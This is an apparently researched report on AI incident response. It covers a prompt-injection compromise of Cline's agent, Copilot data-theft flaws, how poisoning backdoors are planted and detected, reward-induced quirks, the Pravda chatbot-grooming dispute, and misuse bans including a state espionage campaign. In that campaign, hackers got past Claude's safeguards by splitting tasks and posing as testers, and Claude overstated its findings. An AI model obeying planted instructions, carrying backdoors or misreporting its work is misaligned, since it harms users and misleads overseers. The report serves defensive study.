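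On 10 February an anonymous emailer told Khan that they held working Cline credentials. Khan told Cline, which answered that it had replaced all its keys, but it had deleted the wrong one. The management page that staff checked showed no active keys because it did not list the exposed one. On 17 February an intruder used that key to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line program, which also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate but unrelated AI agent. The altered version stayed up for about eight hours. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) cites about 4,000 downloads, which is not a count of machines. Nobody found malicious code in the release.

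### Where the security response worked

Cline removed the vulnerable agent within half an hour of Khan's publication, though the exposed key stayed active until 17 February. Microsoft was slower, taking about four months from the report to the full fix. The provider of a hosted service such as Copilot can repair it for everyone at once, which is an advantage over ordinary software. Private reporting worked at Microsoft. Aim Labs waited more than four months before publishing, longer than the 90 days Anthropic allows for flaws its models find, and there were no known victims. The same procedure failed at Cline because nobody answered.

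Revoking access was the right step at Cline, but it failed because staff relied on a list instead of testing whether the old key still worked. Conventional traces also helped, because the attack involved key theft and software tampering, which are old crimes with known signs. Khan recognised signs of his own open-source tool in Cline's failed nightly builds, because that tool can leave a clean-up step with no output, which almost never happens otherwise. An outside monitoring firm flagged the altered release 14 minutes after it appeared, according to reports collected in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*.

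### Why lists of known strings fail

The language part of the attack gives defenders much less to put on a blocklist, because rewording a sentence takes even less effort than recompiling malware to change its fingerprint. If an injected instruction has eight phrases and the attacker can word each in five ways, there are 390,625 versions (5 to the power of 8) that mean the same to a model. A blocklist containing one version misses all the others. The attacker can also translate or encode the text.

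Filters that learn from examples do better than lists because they recognise similar wording, but they still have to catch every attempt. If a filter catches 99% of attempts and an attacker sends 100 independently worded ones, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real attempts are not independent, so the figure could be lower or higher, but sending more attempts takes almost no effort.

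Anvilogic, a security vendor, promotes a replacement that the researcher Roccia calls "Indicators of Prompt Compromise", which are patterns in prompts that suggest exploitation or misuse. Patterns that describe an attack's method should stay useful longer than exact strings. They help analysts search old logs and spot attacks copied with little change, but analysts can describe only methods that somebody has already noticed.

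In a data-theft attack, the assistant's behavior after it reads the malicious prompt gives defenders more useful evidence than the prompt's wording, because the attacker can change the wording but the stolen data must still leave the system. Varonis therefore advises Copilot customers to watch for unusual outbound requests. It also advises them to reduce the material Copilot indexes, which limits what an attacker can steal if monitoring fails.

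Cline's advisory, in GitLab's *Unauthorized npm publish of cline@2.3.0 with modified postinstall script* (2026), attributes the altered release to a compromised publishing token and reports that Cline has revoked it. The advisory is accurate but covers only the last step of the attack. Its low severity rating made one outside researcher suspicious, and *Raptor Finds Root Cause of Cline's Supply-Chain Compromise* traces the token back to the AI agent. Cline's post-mortem describes the whole chain and is much more useful than the advisory to anyone running a similar agent.

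Cline removed the design flaw by deleting the agent and stopping its release jobs from using the shared storage. It could do this because sorting bug reports by machine was a convenience. Microsoft can't remove Copilot's ability to read email without removing much of the product. Whether a company changes the design after an incident therefore seems to depend partly on how much it needs the feature, which no incident procedure determines.

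The underlying weakness has not been fixed. In June 2026, Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security, called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*). A month later, four research teams broke AI agents in four ways within ten days, and *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) traced all four attacks to the same flaw.

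### When publishing helps

Security researchers who find a jailbreak or a prompt injection have to decide whom to tell. Publishing informs both defenders and attackers, so whether it does more good than harm depends on how many attackers already know and what defenders can do with the information.

A simple model with invented numbers can compare publishing a jailbreak with keeping quiet about it. Suppose the jailbreak would do 100 units of harm a month if every capable attacker knew it and nobody defended against it. Let *k* be the share of attackers who already know it, and *d* the share of the harm that defenders could prevent if all of them knew about it. If nobody publishes the jailbreak, the monthly harm is 100 × *k*. If someone does, every attacker knows it, and the monthly harm is 100 × (1 − *d*). Publishing therefore does less harm when *k* + *d* is greater than 1.

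Another option is a private report to one developer. Attackers learn nothing from it, but it reaches fewer defenders, which matters because the same jailbreak often works on other companies' models. In a hypothetical case, one informed developer could prevent 10% of the harm and all defenders together could prevent 30%, since no complete fix exists.

| Harm per month | Stay silent | Tell one developer | Publish |
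|---|---|---|---|
| The jailbreak circulates widely (*k* = 90%) | 90 | 81 | 70 |
| Only its finder knows it, with a small chance that others hit on it (*k* = 2%) | 2 | 1.8 | 70 |

Publishing the circulating jailbreak gives attackers little, and it lets other developers test their own models and companies that use the models watch for it. Publishing the jailbreak known only to its finder would multiply the harm by 35, so the finder should report it privately. If a nearly complete fix then raises *d* to 99%, the harm after publication is 1 unit and publishing is the best choice. The usual order in coordinated disclosure (report, repair, publish) follows from these numbers, but only where a repair exists. Without one, *d* is still 30% when the waiting period ends.

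*k* is the number that finders know least about, and it rises while they wait. Other researchers had already published the pattern of misconfiguration behind Cline's vulnerability, Khan's own tool for the later stage was public, and by the end of January somebody was trying it out. Khan could still have thought that only he knew about the vulnerability. An attacker had apparently learned of it from his test page, while Cline's defenders didn't know because their inbox went unread. After 39 days, publishing was easy to justify because Cline could remove the whole problem by switching off one feature, so *d* was close to 100%. Publishing probably didn't cause the altered release either, because the suspicious builds came before Khan published.

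The case for secrecy about prompt injection in general is even weaker, because attackers already know the method. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to push visiting agents into making cryptocurrency payments. Secrecy can still protect a particular working attack chain against a particular product, and perhaps a jailbreak that unlocks something very dangerous, where a wrong guess about *k* would do far more harm.

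### Do existing reporting systems fit?

Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues argue in *Mind the Gap* (2025) that neither kind of existing reporting can handle attacks on AI, and that adapting either is "doomed to fail". Reporting on general AI harms leaves out the attacker. The draft standards build on an OECD form whose 29 fields cover matters such as who was harmed and how badly, but not who carried out an attack or what they exploited. Without that information, whoever receives a report can't judge whether to alert everyone or only the companies that need to build a defence.

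There are other arguments against using ordinary cybersecurity reporting for AI flaws. It catalogues flaws in particular programs, but the known weaknesses of AI apply to almost every model, so listing them for each product adds little. An attack on a model may work one query at a time, and there may be hundreds of ways to construct it, which would overwhelm a process that has lawyers, engineers and press officers working on each report. Companies keep their models and data secret, so outsiders can't easily check a report. Causes are hard to establish because planted training data and poor training data can produce the same fault. Coordinated disclosure also depends on fixing a flaw before publishing it, and a fix may never come.

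One paper proposes collecting evidence of which known weaknesses attackers actually exploit. Companies would gather harmful prompts and release them in batches, called disclosure datasets, so that developers could prepare and then train against them together. An independent body would receive the reports. To protect a company's secrets, this body could confirm that the same root cause produces the same failure on a public model. The paper acknowledges that this works only if somebody has found the root cause.

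People who would rather extend coordinated disclosure to AI flaws than create a new institution can cite EchoLeak, where the existing process worked. The finders reported the flaw privately, Microsoft fixed its servers, the flaw got an ordinary CVE number, and the details were published afterwards. Coordinated disclosure has never required a perfect fix, only someone who can reduce the harm before the details come out, and most attacks on assistants depend on a conventional step that a vendor can block. In Cline's case, the problem was that reports went unread, which a new reporting body would not have fixed. Disclosure datasets are also a form of coordinated disclosure, since they keep the private period and the delayed release but report flaws in batches instead of one at a time.

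This reply is strong against "doomed to fail", especially for hosted assistants whose vendor controls the surrounding software. It is weaker for jailbreaks, where the fault is in the model and there may be no conventional link to cut. It also doesn't solve the catalogue problem. EchoLeak and SearchLeak have separate numbers and each flaw counts as fixed, although the model's tendency to follow planted instructions contributed to both. Under the approach of Bieringer and colleagues, they would be two exploits of one known weakness that is still open.

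The existing system also has a catalogue of weakness types, where Microsoft filed SearchLeak under CWE-77, the failure to neutralise special elements in a command. That type comes from ordinary command injection, where a programmer can identify the dangerous characters and remove them. Plain English has no such characters, and NCSC recommends against treating prompt injection as code injection. An engineer who followed the CWE-77 label would look for a better filter, but reducing what the assistant can reach is a more dependable fix.

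## Telling deliberate data poisoning from ordinary data problems

Investigators can usually find the hostile text of a prompt injection in the logs. Data poisoning leaves them less evidence, because the attacker plants the material in the training data, perhaps months before anyone uses the model. Suppose a company's assistant begins recommending an obscure software library whenever users mention payroll. Somebody may have seeded the web with pages promoting the library, but a contractor may instead have supplied a careless batch of examples, or the developer may have rewarded the wrong thing in training. According to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), behaviour like that of a backdoor can result from "malicious activities or benign failures". A backdoor is a hidden response that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase.

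### How few documents an attacker needs

Researchers used to assume that, to poison a model, an attacker had to control a fixed share of its training data, say 0.1%, which would be an impractical amount of text for a large model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint project of the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models proportionally more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the text. Each document contained ordinary writing, then a trigger, then gibberish, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

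The attack worked with 250 poisoned documents at every model size tested, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. It failed with 100. The same pattern held in fine-tuning, the later training that adapts a model to a purpose. The number of poisoned examples determined whether the attack succeeded, even when the number of clean ones rose from 1,000 to 100,000.

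This makes poisoned documents very hard to find statistically. For the largest model, the 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text. If an average document has 1,000 tokens (word fragments), that model's 260 billion tokens come to 260 million documents, and a reviewer who reads 10,000 of them at random has about a 1% chance of seeing a poisoned one. An automatic filter that caught all 250 but wrongly flagged one clean document in a thousand would still leave reviewers to pick out the 250 from about 260,000 clean ones. Doubling the dataset would double the false alarms without increasing the number of documents the attacker needs.

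Souly and colleagues chose gibberish because it is easy to measure, and a subtler behaviour might need more documents. They also did not test whether a backdoor survives the post-training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate experiment with a backdoor that switched a model from English to German, further training on clean data slowly weakened the effect. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, therefore goes too far in treating a full retrain as the only fix for poisoned weights. It also calls a model with 13 billion parameters very large, though the model it tested has 405 billion.

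### Four ways to look for the cause

Investigators with a misbehaving model can try four methods, and it makes sense to start with the cheapest.

| Method | What they need | What they get | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check what changed and where the data came from | Version history and records of each dataset | A shortlist of changes and suppliers | Low if the records exist |
| Search for a trigger | The model itself | Phrases that may set off the behaviour | Moderate, with no retraining |
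| Trace the fault to training examples | The model, all its training data and an example of the fault | A set of examples that probably caused it | Minutes to hours for an image classifier, far more for a large language model |
| Retrain without the suspect data | The training set-up and a list of suspect data | A test of whether that data caused the fault | Up to a full training run |

If someone kept records of when each dataset was added, they can quickly identify the source of a problem, for instance when the payroll recommendations began as soon as a new dataset went in. They don't explain how the bad data got there, since an honest supplier can pass on data that someone else poisoned.

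Outsiders have no such records, so DFRLab searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers train on, for known propaganda. It then gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model, the opening sentence of an article and checked whether the model could continue it. The model reproduced, almost word for word, an article by the Russian state broadcaster RT about American "biolabs" in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times in 2023. DFRLab could not get the model to reproduce anything from Reliable Russian News, a site in another Russian influence operation, although the archive held nearly 10,000 of its pages. So finding a document in a public archive does not prove that a developer trained on it, and even a memorised document may not have affected the behaviour under investigation.

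The trigger search is designed for models whose training data investigators cannot see. Microsoft's scanner, *Trigger in the Haystack*, relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise their poisoned examples. It samples text from the model, extracts recurring strings, and ranks them by their effect on the model's output and its attention, the weight it gives to each part of the input. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner recovered a working trigger from most but not all of six models on a task that involved writing insecure code. It may also miss triggers that depend on context.

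*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) sampled 512 texts from a model with a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one text was related to the backdoor, and it would not have triggered it. A scan that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that a model has no backdoor.

A trigger that an investigator finds may not be the one the attacker planted. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted ones also made backdoored models give harmful answers. An investigator who finds such a word but can't find it in the training data could wrongly conclude that nobody tampered with the data.

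The third method, data attribution, estimates how much each training example contributed to a particular output. *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2021) tested a standard technique, the influence function, on image classifiers. On a small dataset, its precision (the share of flagged examples that were poisoned) and recall (the share of poisoned examples it found) were both below 69%. On a dataset of 1.3 million images, it had not finished after 15 days on four graphics processors.

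"Poison Forensics" argues that poisoned examples work as a group, and it describes a tool that looks for such groups. The tool splits the training data into two clusters according to how each example affects the model's parameters. It then makes the model "unlearn" one cluster, through extra training that approximates never having seen it, and replays the input that went wrong. If the model still makes the same mistake at least as confidently, the tool rules out that cluster. It repeats the process on the remaining data until it cannot rule out any more. Average precision was at least 98.4% and average recall at least 96.8%, and the slowest task took about three and a half hours.

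These results concern image and malware classifiers. In the standard backdoor tests, a tenth of the training data was poisoned, whereas Souly and colleagues succeeded with 0.00016%. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, later traced poison to individual participants in federated learning, where many parties train one model without pooling their data. None of this work shows that investigators could trace poison in a language model trained on much of the web.

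Shan and colleagues' tool can also help determine whether poisoning occurred. An ordinary mistake depends on the model as a whole, so unlearning either cluster of training data should change it. If that happens in the first round, the tool rules out poison as the cause. In tests, it did so correctly for all 500 ordinary mistakes, 100 from each of five datasets.

But those mistakes were scattered, and a careless supplier would cause a different kind. If a contractor labels 5,000 pictures of vans "ambulance", the error comes from a compact group of examples, just as it would in an attack. Presumably, the tool would identify the group correctly but be unable to tell carelessness from malice. Shan and colleagues also warn of a "false flag", in which an attacker crafts an error so that the tool blames an innocent data provider. They want reliable records of where the data came from, and a person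 to confirm any finding, before anyone assigns blame.

Retraining without the suspect data is the most direct test of whether that data caused the problem, but it may be too expensive for a large model. Unlearning is a cheaper approximation. Even a clear result can mislead if investigators have found only some of the poisoned documents. Since 100 documents were too few to plant the gibberish backdoor, investigators who found and removed 150 of 250 poisoned documents might see the backdoor vanish. They could then close the case while the source of the other 100 was still contributing to their next dataset.

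### A strange habit that OpenAI traced to its own training

Innocent causes can be just as hard to see. Crawlers collect falsehoods, spam and jokes along with everything else. The Llama model in DFRLab's tests had memorised phone numbers from companies' press releases, which were presumably written for people. Developers can also introduce faults through a badly designed reward, the score that tells a model which of its answers are good. Training for one narrow purpose can change a model's behaviour in other areas, and a model can pass a quirk on to its successors if the developer trains them on its output.

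All three of these mechanisms appear in OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026). After GPT-5.1 launched, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175%. The habit grew in later models, and OpenAI found it was concentrated among users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality. Nerdy answers were 2.5% of the total but contained 66.7% of the uses of "goblin". To an outsider, this could have looked like a backdoor triggered by the personality setting.

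OpenAI then compared answers to the same tasks with and without the creatures. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the goblin answers higher in 76.2% of the datasets checked. During training, goblins became more common by nearly the same proportion in samples with and without the Nerdy setting. OpenAI concluded that the habit had spread from one setting to the others. It also found many goblins in the data used to fine-tune GPT-5.5, which is consistent with models learning the habit from earlier models' answers.

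The explanation is persuasive because OpenAI could inspect a reward it had designed and show that the reward favoured the odd behaviour. OpenAI does not report retraining the same model without that reward, so the evidence is a strong correlation with a plausible mechanism. OpenAI dropped the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training, so OpenAI had to add an instruction about goblins for that model in its coding agent, Codex.

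### The dispute over the Pravda network

People investigating propaganda in chatbots usually have only the chatbots' answers, without the rewards, training data and internal measurements that OpenAI had. This helps explain why they disagree about the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites. According to the AI Incident Database, the network targets 49 countries and published 3.6 million articles in 2024. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) describes the sites as republishing Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, so most of the articles are not the network's own.

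*A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) reports an audit by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, in which ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from the network 33% of the time. The audit used 15 false stories, according to The Decoder, and the chatbots identified the story as disinformation in 48.2% of answers. As evidence of intent, Sadeghi and Blachez cite John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, who told a conference of Russian officials that spreading Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". This practice is now called "LLM grooming".

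Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found much lower rates. They gave 13 prompts to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 in April 2025, repeating each from Manchester and Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site, usually while casting doubt on the claim. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim. They criticised NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts, for using obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, and for mixing up answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it.

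The researchers attributed the citations of Pravda to data voids, topics on which reliable sources have published little, so a search returns whatever exists. All 34 citations came in response to narrow questions about details missing from mainstream coverage, and none came from the three prompts about widely debunked claims. They reasoned that if grooming had worked, the citations would have appeared across all kinds of questions.

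That reasoning is good evidence of how Pravda's articles reach users, but weaker evidence of what the network intends. Someone who wanted to influence chatbots could target data voids because nobody else is publishing there. Alyukov and colleagues accept this possibility but think it unlikely for Pravda, which mass-translates stories whether or not the Western media have covered them. DFRLab thinks the network "almost certainly" aims to shape what models say. Both views can be correct, since a deliberate campaign may still succeed only where there is a data void.

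Neither audit shows that anyone poisoned training data. Chatbots with web search can quote a page published yesterday, and a developer can stop this by blocking the site. Whether Pravda's articles have changed the models themselves is still unknown. By November 2025 Common Crawl held about 40,000 of Pravda's English-language pages, up from 37 articles a year earlier. But the training data of the Llama model ends in December 2023, before most of those pages existed.

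The Global Disinformation Index (GDI) drew all the questions in *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) from data voids. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each repeated contested or false claims in about 70% of answers. Mistral presented the claim as true in 48% of those answers, and Claude in 28%. GDI then approximated removing the suspect data by blocking 191 sites. This cut the number of answers in which those sites appeared in Claude's search results from 30 of 34 to one, but about as many answers as before agreed with the claim. The sample is too small to settle much, but the result suggests that the claims can reach a model by other routes.

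The latest evidence fits neither explanation well. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), a study for NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, examined 18,263 answers from four assistants about Latvia's 2026 election. Answers in Russian cited sources owned or influenced by hostile states 34.6% of the time, compared with 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. The Pravda network accounted for only 1% of those citations, and there was no rise before the vote, which counts against a coordinated campaign. But the sources appeared most often on well-documented topics, where there should not be a data void. The study mainly attributes the pattern to how assistants choose sources in Russian. Citing a source is also different from repeating a falsehood, and most of these answers were factually sound.

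### A gap that a campaign filled

Search engines had the same problem before chatbots did. In September 2020 people noticed that an image search for "Jewish baby strollers" returned pictures of portable ovens, a joke about the Holocaust. No such product exists, so almost nothing else matched the words. *Antisemitic memes in image results highlight vulnerabilities in search*, from Search Engine Land, quotes a Google statement that its systems rely largely on matching a query to the words beside images on a page. Search Engine Roundtable reported that Bing and DuckDuckGo had the same problem, and that people had made images to match the query and then did the same for "Jewish bunk beds".

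This was a mixed-cause incident, because it required both the gap and the malice. The intent was still unclear. Researchers at the Network Contagion Research Institute told JTA, a Jewish news agency, that Google's algorithm might instead have misidentified the oven as a stroller because of an antisemitic meme from 2017. Whoever made the meme meant to offend, but may not have been thinking about search results. News coverage made the problem worse, because reputable sites published screenshots and search engines could then find the images there too.

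Google did not need to settle the question before removing the meme from its image search. Campaign Against Antisemitism's *Following discussions with CAA, Google acts to remove disgusting “Jewish baby stroller* (2020) reported that Google had done so by 1 October.

### Reporting a cause without a motive

An investigator who cannot establish intent can still report useful results by treating cause, coordination and motive as separate findings. They can rate each one as high, moderate or low confidence, the scale US investigators use for attribution. In the payroll case, retraining might show with high confidence that 180 web pages caused the recommendations. If the pages share unusual wording and all appeared in the same week, the investigator can say with moderate confidence that somebody coordinated them. The investigator may still not know whether that person wanted to influence AI models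 or only to advertise to accountants. Calling the incident "data poisoning" would imply that the person wanted to influence the models.

Some evidence does bear on motive. A meaningless string repeated across documents from unrelated authors is hard to explain as an accident, especially if the text after it has nothing to do with the text before it, as in the documents Souly and colleagues made. The habit of mentioning goblins, by contrast, came with similar habits involving raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, as one would expect from a reward for a playful style. Neither pattern is conclusive, because an attacker can write natural-looking documents and a broken web page can repeat nonsense thousands of times.

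Much of the response is the same whether or not the contamination was deliberate. The company should save copies of the pages, remove them from its next dataset and tell other developers who train on the same sources. It should withhold only working triggers, including accidental ones, until it has repaired the model. It needs evidence of intent before it accuses a supplier or calls the police.

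## Stopping misuse through account bans, threat reports and police referral

Investigators usually have better evidence of intent in a misuse case than in a data poisoning case, because the customer typed the requests into the company's own system. Weeks of requests can reveal a plan even if each one looks harmless.

### From a flagged conversation to a closed account

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company handles users who may be planning violence. Automated systems scan messages and behaviour for warning signs, using blocklists, tools that match files by their hashes, and classifiers (models trained to recognise categories such as threats). Trained staff then read whatever the systems flag, along with the surrounding conversation and the user's past behaviour, since a question about a stabbing may come from a novelist. They can dismiss the flag,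 send the case for closer review or ban the user. A ban may cover the person's other accounts, and OpenAI tries to stop them from opening new ones. Users can appeal.

Scammers and hackers often run many accounts, so investigators also try to find all the ones that belong to the same operator. Operators sometimes make this easier, as in a case described in OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026). The owners of a set of accounts used invented personas to encourage online criticism of the United States, and they revealed the group's security precautions when they had ChatGPT polish their internal work reports.

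Companies then pass on what they learn to other firms, victims and the authorities. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network in Cambodia that ran investment, romance and gambling scams and impersonated police. OpenAI began investigating after a lead from WhatsApp, and later sent further signals to industry partners and the authorities. Google's threat intelligence team found criminals who had used an AI model to help discover and exploit a software flaw unknown to its maker. Sandra Joyce, who heads the team, says in *Testimony of Sandra Joyce* (2026) that Google worked with the maker to patch the flaw before the criminals could use it widely. Her team also feeds what it learns into Google's classifiers and models. The largest developers can also exchange such information privately through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum.

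The last step is often a public threat report, which names or codenames the group and describes its methods.

### Why the security approach fits

Security response suits misuse better than any other kind of AI incident because misuse involves an opponent who watches and adapts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian espionage group that used AI agents to check whether security products had detected its malware and, if so, to rebuild it until it went undetected again. Publishing the exact pattern a company's classifiers look for would help such a group.

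The provider is also better placed than most victims to see the whole operation. Lee, of the security training organization SANS Institute, argues in *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model* that when hackers work through a commercial AI service, the targets' security teams cannot see the opening stages. This is slightly overstated, since a model that scans a company's network leaves traces there. But each target sees only its own scan, while the provider can see one customer scanning thirty targets.

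A ban is a weaker remedy than evicting an intruder. Nobody has broken into the AI company, and the banned customer keeps any access they have gained to other people's networks. They can also switch to another AI provider. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that threat actors may use different AI models at different points in their work.

Sometimes an attacker uses someone else's account. Criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, stole API keys, which let a company's software use an AI model. Anthropic reports that one attacker used a stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Banning the account behind the key would punish a victim, who needs a warning and a new key.

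### The espionage campaign of September 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known misuse case. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in Claude Code, its coding agent, and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it codenamed GTG-1002. The group had targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

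The hackers had built a framework around Claude Code that split each intrusion into small technical tasks and handed them to several copies of Claude. Each task looked legitimate by itself. The hackers also told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. After a human chose a target, Claude mapped its network, looked for flaws, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by its value to an intelligence service.

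Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a human spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In a shorter web summary, Anthropic estimated that humans made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign.

The percentage covers only the running of the attacks, not the preparation. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said that building the framework was the hardest part and that people did it. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, he estimated that the same operation would have needed a team of about ten without Claude. Claude also reported obtaining passwords that did not work and presented public information as a discovery, so the hackers had to check its results.

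Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation and banned accounts as it found them. CISA warns network defenders against such piecemeal blocking, but here it was probably right, because any account left open would have let the group keep using Claude to attack other organisations, and Anthropic could still study its own logs after a ban. Bans could not remove intruders from victims' networks, however, and evidence suggested that the group had handed its access to some of those networks over to other teams. Anthropic notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

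### The missing indicators

When Anthropic published the case in November, security specialists complained that they could not use it. One consultant rated the publication "90% Flex 10% Value" (The Stack, *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*). The researcher Kevin Beaumont pointed out that it contained no indicators of compromise and that existing tools could already detect the techniques. Without indicators, an organisation cannot tell whether the same campaign hit it too (Murray, 2025, *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*).

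Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it, but did not want to make them public. This answers the charge that nobody received them, but does not help organisations outside that group. The usual reason for secrecy, to avoid alerting attackers, was weak by then because the hackers had already learned from the bans that Anthropic had found them. Publishing a list of their servers would have revealed much less than publishing how Anthropic's detection works.

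On the other hand, the list might not have been very useful, because the group relied mostly on open-source tools that legitimate testers also use, and servers are easy to replace. Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, asked for information that would have stayed useful for longer: the prompts, code samples, failures, and how often humans had to step in. A safety investigator would want much the same information, and other AI developers could have used it to test their own safeguards.

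Outsiders could not check the attribution either. Klein cited overlaps with the servers and behaviour of earlier Chinese groups, and targets that would interest China's Ministry of State Security. The hackers also worked office hours, took weekends off and seem to have stopped for a Chinese holiday. He said there was other evidence he could not disclose. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that a Chinese state group would choose an American model whose owner was likely to catch it, and suggested that the hackers wanted publicity. That is speculation, and only Anthropic has the logs that might settle it.

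A small error shows the same dependence. Anthropic's summary first gave the attack's speed as "thousands of requests per second". The next day the company corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second. Lee still used the wrong figure when he wrote about a congressional hearing held that December.

### What threat reports leave out

Anthropic's September 2026 report is more useful to defenders. It covers December 2025 to August 2026 and seven kinds of harm, including cyberattacks, scams, biological misuse and the copying of models. It names the Russian group's malware and includes indicators of compromise. The group tampered with hotel Wi-Fi to infect guests' devices, and Microsoft's description of the same method in July provides some outside corroboration. But nobody outside Anthropic has audited the cases as a whole, and the company decides which ones to publish.

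The reports also lack an estimate of total misuse, so readers cannot tell what share was caught. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, which would be nearly all of them if 900 accounts were misusing Claude in this way, but only about one in twelve if there were 10,000. Anthropic says its published cases "aren't typical misuse", so readers cannot use them to estimate how common any type is. It also found no malicious cyber activity on its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, and credits Mythos-class safeguards with making such work much harder. However, it could have reached the same finding if some attackers had escaped detection.

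The companies also don't measure how many banned users come back. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) includes a message from a "pig butchering" network, which builds relationships with victims before taking their money. OpenAI had already reported that network in 2025. A group that appears in a second report may have returned after a ban, but to judge whether bans work, readers would need to know what share of banned operators reappear and how long it takes.

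These gaps exist partly because a threat report is also publicity, and dramatic cases make better publicity than a table of missed detections would. Semafor's *Cybercrime as marketing material works for Anthropic* cites research finding that companies can appear transparent by disclosing bad news about themselves, but that vague or repetitive disclosures can backfire.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

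On 10 February 2026, eight months after OpenAI banned her ChatGPT account, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar shot her mother and stepbrother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed an educational assistant and five children aged 12 and 13 at her former school, before dying by suicide.

In a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described how the company had handled the Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account. An automated system flagged the account in June 2025, and staff considered whether to ban it and whether to report it to the police. They banned it for breaking the usage policy but told nobody outside the company, because they did not see the "credible and imminent planning" that a report required. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police confirmed that OpenAI contacted them after the shooting (Vancouver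 Sun, *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT*, 2026).

Other accounts suggest that the decision was contested. Edelson, a law firm acting for the plaintiffs, says in *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* that roughly a dozen employees reviewed the activity and that some wanted to call the police. British Columbia alleges that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders overruled them. The allegation, which no court has tested, relies on whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026).

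The ban did not keep her off ChatGPT. OpenAI has a system for spotting banned users who open new accounts, but discovered her second account only after her name became public. Outsiders know of few cases in which a banned user returned, and they know of this one only because of what she did.

OpenAI has since changed its criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases, and a user no longer has to mention a target, a method and a time before staff can call the police. O'Leary wrote that under the new rules OpenAI would report the June 2025 account. The company still describes its test as an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, so the change is mostly in how it interprets that test. It also promised Canadian police a direct point of contact, and the German broadcaster DW later reported that it had set one up.

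O'Leary dated the work with experts to "several months ago". If the looser criteria were in force before 10 February, OpenAI could have applied them to accounts it had banned under the old ones, and Van Rootselaar's would have met them. O'Leary mentions no such review. Air accident investigators would probably have asked about one, because other companies could immediately adopt the practice of rechecking old cases whenever a threshold changes.

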